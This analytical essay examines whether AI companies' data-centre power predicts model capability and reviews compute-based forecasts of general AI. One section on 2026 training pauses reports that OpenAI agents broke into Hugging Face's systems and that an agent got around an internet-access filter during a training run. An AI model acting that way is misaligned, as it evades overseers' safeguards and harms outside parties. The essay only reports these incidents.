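The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that built a strong model with little compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 1,300 chips for 90 days. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2024 imply about 1.55 kW of capacity per H100-equivalent, so a run of that length would have needed about 2 MW. GPT-4.5 took around 66 times as many chip-hours, by the middle estimate above.

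The 2 MW figure excludes DeepSeek's experiments, its earlier models and serving its users, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.6 GW, which covers all of these uses. It does show that a final training run can use a tiny fraction of the power of a leading company's fleet and still produce a competitive model. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality.

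Open models that run on small machines are also catching up quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including the Intelligence Index. Going by OpenAI's own scores, the frontier advanced 12 to 17 ECI points in a year, so the difference in capability is real but doesn't last long. Benchmarks may overstate how capable small models are.

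Large fleets may still be necessary, because some of these followers use distillation to learn from models that were trained on large fleets. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion on R&D compute, and both were still behind the frontier. Power seems to matter more for reaching a capability first than for matching it a year later.

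### Delays, shared methods and similar fleets

A defender of power as a measure can say that all these comparisons are too imprecise to count against it, partly because a company's capacity can grow between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 and released it early the next year, when the company had many more chips. Grok 4.7 could be a similar case, because Colossus 2 doubled in size between January and April 2026 and much of the site may have been added too late to contribute to the model. Later Grok models would be a better test.

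It is fair to object that a company's models may lag behind its power capacity, but if the delay can be adjusted freely, the theory can be made to fit any evidence. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while a company that already has its chips can train and release a model within a year. OpenAI's capacity tripled each year, so a defender of the theory who may choose any delay between 6 and 18 months can choose between capacity figures that differ by as much as threefold. For the claim to be useful, the delay would have to be fixed before anyone looks at the scores.

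Shared methods also blur the comparison between companies' power capacity and their models. When a company with many chips discovers a better technique, its rivals often learn of it through publications, rumours or the new model's behaviour. Their models then improve without any added power capacity. The comparison therefore understates the benefit of a large fleet, because rivals share in it.

Power also looks less important than it is because the leading companies' fleets are similar in size. Height helps in basketball, but it is a poor predictor of who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. OpenAI's fleet was 2.8 times the size of xAI's. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase, that would give OpenAI an advantage of about 7 points if both companies used the same share of their fleets for training. If xAI's share were twice OpenAI's, a difference as large as the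 one between MiniMax and OpenAI, more than half of that advantage would disappear. Methods and data can easily outweigh what remains, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute.

A company's power capacity is a reasonable guide to whether it can compete at the frontier, but a poor guide to which of the frontier companies is ahead. The strongest evidence that capacity matters is that the leaders all have a lot of it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that Epoch AI put ahead in agentic coding, each probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their success helped to pay for those chips, so the pattern overstates the effect of power alone, but OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 without tens of thousands of them.

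### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training while its data centres remained in place. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

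A second pause followed in September, after an agent got around a filter on its internet access during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

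A pause in training reduces the training time or the share of capacity used in the formula that links power to training compute, but it doesn't change IT power. A developer that loses two weeks of a 90-day run and keeps its deadline has 16% less training compute. If it extends the deadline by two weeks instead, the run finishes later with the same compute. Satellite estimates would not detect the pause, because they are based on cooling equipment, which stays in place when the chips are idle. Even metered electricity use might change little if the company moved the chips to other experiments or to serving customers with older models.

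Losing two weeks matters little given the other uncertainties in these comparisons. The September pause could matter more, because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. During a long pause, a company could keep adding power capacity while its most capable models stayed the same.

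## Dating general AI from power and compute

Forecasters who date general AI from data centres work in three steps. They project how much computing capacity developers will have, convert it into effective compute, and assume how much effective compute general AI requires. If growth is steady, the waiting time is

years = log(required ÷ current effective compute) / log(yearly growth in training compute × yearly software progress)

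Outsiders can estimate data-centre capacity fairly well, but they disagree widely about software progress, and nobody can measure how much compute general AI requires until it exists. A date that seems to be based on data-centre power may therefore depend mainly on a guess about software progress or the compute required.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra started from GPT-3, which had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and projected how fast effective compute would grow.

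Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train general AI. Her central anchors assumed a model that does about as much computation as a human brain. The compute needed to train it depended on whether it had to learn from tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, since longer tasks take more computation per lesson. Her highest anchor, 10^45 FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. After weighting and combining the anchors, she thought there was about an even chance that 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times GPT-3's training compute, would be enough with the methods of 2020. Her median date for general AI was in the 2050s.

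By 2026 most forecasters thought that was too late. Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error to the assumed growth rates. It draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Cotra's assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, against Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
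| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Software progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Years to gain a factor of a trillion | 22 | 12 |

The last row applies the formula above. Correcting only software progress would cut the wait from 22 years to 13, and correcting only training compute would cut it to 18. The formula is cruder than either model, but Crox found a similar effect when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, which moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

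Cotra based her rate mainly on the AlexNet study, which found software progress of about 1.7× a year. She then lowered that figure, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built. She also warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model. Alexander attributes the error mainly to AlexNet being an easy target to match.

Alexander mentions that Crox's 2030 date agrees with current expectations, but this is weak confirmation because many current forecasters use similar figures. The software progress rate of 3× a year is also uncertain. If the rate were 1.9×, as implied by the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, a trillionfold gain would take 14 years instead of 12.

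The compute requirement is also untested. Alexander argues that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave a plausible one near the middle. If compute grows 10.7× a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about a year, compared with almost two years at Cotra's 3.6×. The choice of anchor therefore matters less now than it seemed to in 2020, but only if growth stays fast. Even then, the date would move by about a decade if the evolutionary anchor is right.

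Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of general AI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values for quantities such as software progress instead of ranges, which would have shown more uncertainty. With ranges, an early date would probably have looked much less surprising.

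### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. He did not think the computation in a brain, or in evolution, is a guide to how much an AI needs. He also expected a new approach to AI whose benefits nobody could express as a multiple of existing compute. He argued that general AI should come sooner than Cotra's median, because either deep learning would succeed early or, if it would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster before then.

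*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make, including some about how her compute estimates relate to an overall forecast. This reasonably defends the report, but it doesn't justify quoting the report's median as a prediction.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error but that the new paradigm has not appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues, however, that reasoning models changed how capability grows with compute, the relationship Cotra relied on. One reader replied that reasoning gave roughly two years of progress almost free, but that further gains of this kind soon cost more than hiring people. Epoch AI's rough estimate of a one-off tenfold gain from early reasoning training also suggests a limited effect. At 10.7× a year, that gain would be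 worth about one year of progress, far too little to explain an error of two decades.

The dispute is partly about when rough estimates work. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* gives the example of estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying and dividing five guessed quantities. If each guess is wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The method fails if one guess is wildly wrong. In Cotra's model, both growth rates were too low, so the errors reinforced each other and compounded over time. Assuming software progress of 1.3× a year when the true rate is 3× makes the estimate of effective compute more than 4,000 times too low after ten years.

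The requirement may also be impossible to state in terms of 2020's methods. In a debate over Yudkowsky's essay, one participant cited measurements from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, but the 1995 program could not practically reach modern strength with any amount of extra computing. If general AI is similarly out of reach for 2020's methods, 10^35 FLOP has no clear meaning as a requirement. Forecasters can avoid this problem by measuring from current models, but they still have to assume that today's methods and their successors lie on one continuous curve.

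### Forecasts stated in gigawatts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave successive training clusters a power figure in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

| Year | Power of largest cluster | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 100 MW | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1 million |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 10 million |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 100 million |

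The figure for 2026 was about right, since Colossus 2 had roughly 1.2 GW of facility power that September. But every row allows 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which assumes that chips never become more efficient. If computing per watt rises by 30% to 40% a year, as the IEA has found, then 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would need about 26 to 35 GW. A developer could therefore keep up with Aschenbrenner's schedule for computing while falling far behind his schedule for power.

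He based his date for general AI, around 2027, on growth in training compute and software efficiency, not on the power column. He estimated that each was growing about 3× a year, or roughly 10× together. Four years at that rate, he argued, would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a bright secondary-school pupil. The forecast depends on his judgement that one more jump of that size would be enough for general AI, which can't be tested with satellite images of data centres.

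One reader of the essays attributed about 40% of the growth in effective compute to rising investment, 20% to better hardware and 40% to better algorithms. If investment stopped rising, effective compute would grow at 60% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale, so growth that would have taken four years would take almost seven.

At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, said that artificial superintelligence would need 400 GW of data-centre power and 200 million chips. He described it as 10,000 times smarter than a human and expected it by 2035, so the power figure is not an estimate for general AI.

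Son's two numbers work out at 2 kW per chip, slightly less than the 2.7 kW of facility power per GB200 chip in Epoch AI's example. With GB200 racks, 400 GW could support a 100-day run of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, 40 times Epoch AI's 10 GW example. Ten years of 30% annual efficiency gains would raise that to almost 3 × 10^31. The amount of computing that 400 GW can support therefore depends heavily on when the data centres are built, and Son's power figure alone is no evidence that either amount would be enough.

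### Nesov's yearly chances

Vladimir Nesov, who does not name a single threshold, thinks most of the chance of general AI comes from unknown breakthroughs, or from scaling working better than expected, and that more compute makes both possible. Some discoveries would follow quickly once developers had enough compute, while others would take years of human research. The yearly chance of general AI should therefore be highest while compute is growing fast and in the few years afterwards.

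In 2025 he put the chance of general AI arriving during the next hundredfold increase in compute at 30%, and he expected that increase by about 2030. He gave another 50% to the thousandfold increase he expected between 2030 and 2045, and 20% to later dates. The chance for each tenfold increase is 15% before 2030 and about 17% from 2030 to 2045, but the chance per year falls from about 6% to a little over 3% because each tenfold increase takes longer. His median was about 2034.

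The expected slowdown comes from limits on spending. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated that the computing speed of a leading training system grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55× a year, while its cost grew about 2.35× a year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considered out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, computing speed grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4× a year. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the growth he expected from 2022 to 2028, around 2,000-fold.

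One respondent to the essay used the supply of chips to estimate later growth at 1.56× a year, with 1.3× from chip production and 1.2× from hardware. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The respondent also suggested that Nvidia's profit margins would collapse if investment slowed, making chips cheaper. Nesov answered that removing the whole margin would be a one-time gain that cut the cost of a training system by about 60% at most and saved less than three of the 22 years.

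Nesov later revised the part of the forecast that depended on power. On his earlier trend, individual training systems would have reached 5 GW in 2028 and 2029, when Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips would be going into data centres. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, his $140 billion system would be close to that size. But he had seen no sign that anyone was planning systems that large, and had taken this to mean that the slowdown would begin early, with compute growing about half as fast from 2026 to 2029 as from 2022 to 2026.

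Then he noticed that Nvidia was designing its Rubin chips mainly for 8-bit training. He estimated that this would let the hardware of 2027 to 2029 do two to four times as much computing per gigawatt as he had assumed. A factor of two came from chips that devote less of their design to 16-bit calculation, and perhaps another factor of two from developers' greater confidence that 8-bit training works even for the largest models. A 2 GW system would then supply the computing he had expected from 5 GW, and the trend could continue. He thought other chip makers would probably follow Nvidia, so the revision would apply to other companies as well as OpenAI.

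The required gain is 2.5-fold, which is within his range. If only the first factor of two occurred, a 2 GW system would fall 20% short, or about two months of growth at 3.55× a year. If neither occurred, the shortfall would be about nine months. An analyst who followed only gigawatts would have seen the largest planned system shrink by 60% and predicted a much longer delay.

Other evidence had also changed his view of the late 2020s. Fairly small models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reasoning training, which persuaded him that this training does more than bring out abilities a model already has. He now thought it more likely that AI companies would earn $100 billion a year before 2030, enough to pay for training systems of 2 to 5 GW. He even considered revenue of a trillion dollars plausible by 2030 to 2032. That could pay for 30 to 50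 GW, but supply chains would probably need until the mid-2030s to deliver a single system of that size.

Nesov said that his timelines had not notably changed. He gave general AI about a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 or 2027, then about 10% a year until 2032, with a median of 2032 or 2033 and lower yearly chances from then on. Projected compute determines how the yearly chances in his forecast rise and fall, but how large they are is a judgement. Someone could accept all his figures for chips and money and still give each tenfold increase in compute a 5% chance of leading to general AI instead of 15%, and evidence about data centres would not show who was right.

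### How far the date moves

The formula at the start of this section shows how much each assumption matters. Under the old pattern, training compute rose a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. At that rate, if general AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's leading models, it is one and a half generations away, and if it needs a million times, it is three.

The table gives the number of years until general AI under two further assumptions about training compute. In the first, training compute grows 5× a year, slightly faster than its average since 2018. In the second, power capacity is frozen and training compute grows only with chip efficiency, at 1.34× a year. The software rates of 2×, 10× and 50× are the low end, centre and high end of Anson Ho's range.

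| Effective compute needed | Training compute | Software 2× a year | Software 10× | Software 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | Grows 5× a year | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | Power frozen, 1.34× a year | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | Grows 5× a year | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | Power frozen, 1.34× a year | 14.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Freezing power delays a thousandfold gain by four years if software progress is slow, but by less than five months at the fastest rate. Power therefore matters a great deal to people who think software progress is slow, while those who believe it is very fast have little reason to watch data centres, at least on this simple calculation.

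Raising the threshold from a thousand times to a million times doubles every waiting time, because a million is a thousand times a thousand. At a software rate of 10×, this adds more to the wait than holding power constant does. The measurements of chips, power and software give no reason to choose a thousand over a million.

The two rows with frozen power use the usual rate of software progress, but progress would probably be slower because some methods save more compute in larger runs. Forethought calculates that about half of the historical gain, on a logarithmic scale, appeared only with more compute. If future progress were also halved on this scale, a rate of 10× a year would fall to about 3.2×, the square root of 10.

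Fewer new experiments would slow progress further. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits the discovery of better methods. In their model, software progress eventually slows in the same proportion as the growth of compute. Going from 5× to 1.34× a year cuts the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of 5.5, so every waiting time becomes 5.5 times as long. For a requirement of 1,000 times, the years with frozen power become:

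| What happens to software progress | 2× a year before the freeze | 10× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues unchanged | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Half of it disappears | 10.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| It slows in proportion to compute | 16.5 | 9.7 | 6.9 |

If software improves 10× a year, freezing data-centre power now would delay general AI by one to eight years, depending on how strongly methods depend on compute. The middle row may exaggerate the loss a little, because better chips would still allow somewhat larger runs. The bottom row shows the long-term effect and leaves out any delay before progress slows. It also leaves out the possibility that automated researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

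At constant power, training compute rises 1.34× a year only if a company keeps replacing old machines with new ones. But the company can also give a larger share of its machines to a single run. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so it could have trained a model with several times as much compute without any new power by diverting machines from experiments and customers. A freeze on power would therefore not immediately limit the largest training run.

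### How much capacity is coming

Companies have no plans for a freeze. In a note of 24 November 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs projected that the United States could add 52 GW of data-centre capacity in 2028 alone, according to The Business Times' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand*. That is almost three times the 18 GW expected for 2026, and it covers all data centres, not only those for AI.

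The Capitalist's *AI boom to nearly triple US data-center power by 2028* notes that roughly half of the 52 GW is not yet under construction. Head Topics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026) adds that Goldman has already allowed for delays and cancellations at historical rates. Local opposition or new regulation after the midterm elections could make delays and cancellations more common than that. Goldman's model of the gas market assumes average additions of only 28 GW a year from 2027 to 2035.

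In October, Goldman had forecast total US capacity of 64 GW at the end of 2026 and 90 GW at the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. Adding 52 GW in 2028 would bring the total to 142 GW. If every project that has not started slipped into 2029, the total at the end of 2028 would be about 116 GW, and growth that year would be 29% instead of 58%. Some projects will probably slip, since a large site can take more than three years to reach a gigawatt.

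Goldman also projects AI data-centre growth worldwide. TMTPost's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* gives annual additions of about 20 GW in 2026, 35 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028, of which Goldman considers about 35 GW relatively low-risk. If the world then kept adding 57 GW a year, total additions since the start of 2026 would reach Son's 400 GW in early 2034.

These figures are hard to reconcile with training compute that keeps growing 5× a year. The power added annually grows 1.75× in 2027 and 1.6× in 2028. Chips become 1.34× as efficient each year, so the compute added annually grows only 2.3× and then 2.2×. A developer could still increase its training runs fivefold by taking a larger share of the industry's chips, using a larger share of its own chips for one model or training for longer. But neither share can exceed 100%, and a run that takes several years would produce an outdated model.

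### Lead times

Epoch AI expects growth in computing to slow even if investors remain willing to pay, because larger projects take longer to build. For different levels of investment, it estimated the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
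| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times rise by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times the current sum at once, because the returns are uncertain. Epoch AI expects them to invest in stages, checking the results of each stage before funding the next. Longer projects take longer to produce results, which delays the next investment.

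In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and the value was growing about 2.2× a year. That trend would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI, allowing for longer lead times, puts the date around 2035. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars would buy about 33 GW.

The size of the delay is uncertain. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI considers it plausible that lead times grow much more slowly than in its central estimate. The assumption that investors wait for results looks only partly right so far. Anthropic signed deals for several more gigawatts after its revenue tripled in early 2026, as the argument predicts, but many of its later commitments require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

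Epoch AI's argument applies to a company's total computing. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years as companies gave training a larger share of that total. The largest models can therefore keep growing for a while after growth in total computing begins to slow.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how such a slowdown would affect capability. They measure capability by the 50% time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

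In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the growth of software efficiency, A, depends on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up the search. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Training and experimental compute grow together in the model, so a constant horizon trend implies

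growth of time horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute

where both are logarithmic rates. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A common slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after adjusting for models that had too little or too much training data for their size. The researchers do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

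They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps to its trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, they projected that a model with a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and more of its growth to one month falls in the slow period. One month is an interesting milestone because, according to Alexander, the AI Futures team of forecasters guessed that serious self-improvement would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. The horizon covers only software tasks, which are just part of what general AI would have to do.

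The forecast depends on the assumption that compute drives the whole trend. Alexander points out that time horizons began to rise faster around 2024, when developers started training reasoning models. If compute growth did not speed up at the same time, better methods must have changed the relationship between compute and time horizons, and they could do so again. Whitfill and colleagues also leave research labour out of their main model. When they include it, slower compute growth still slows progress, but by less if the supply of human or AI researchers keeps growing.

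One reply to *Slowdown After 2028* argued that AI progress trails compute by two or three years, because developers need time to learn to carry out much larger training runs and find the data for them, and researchers can keep finding improvements with the machines they already have. By that estimate, if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

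Whitfill and colleagues expect a faster adjustment, on the order of months while compute is still growing quickly. Different values of λ explain much of the disagreement. Their equation implies that if experimental compute had been tripling every year and then stopped growing, the rate of software progress would halve after 0.9/λ years. This is about 11 months if λ = 1. If λ = 0.4, meaning that doubling experimental compute speeds up research by only about a third, it is 2.3 years, close to the commenter's guess.

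With a lag of that length, models could keep improving at nearly the old rate in 2029 and 2030 after growth in computing had slowed, and observers might wrongly conclude that compute had never mattered much. A forecaster who assumed no lag would expect weaker models two or three years too early.
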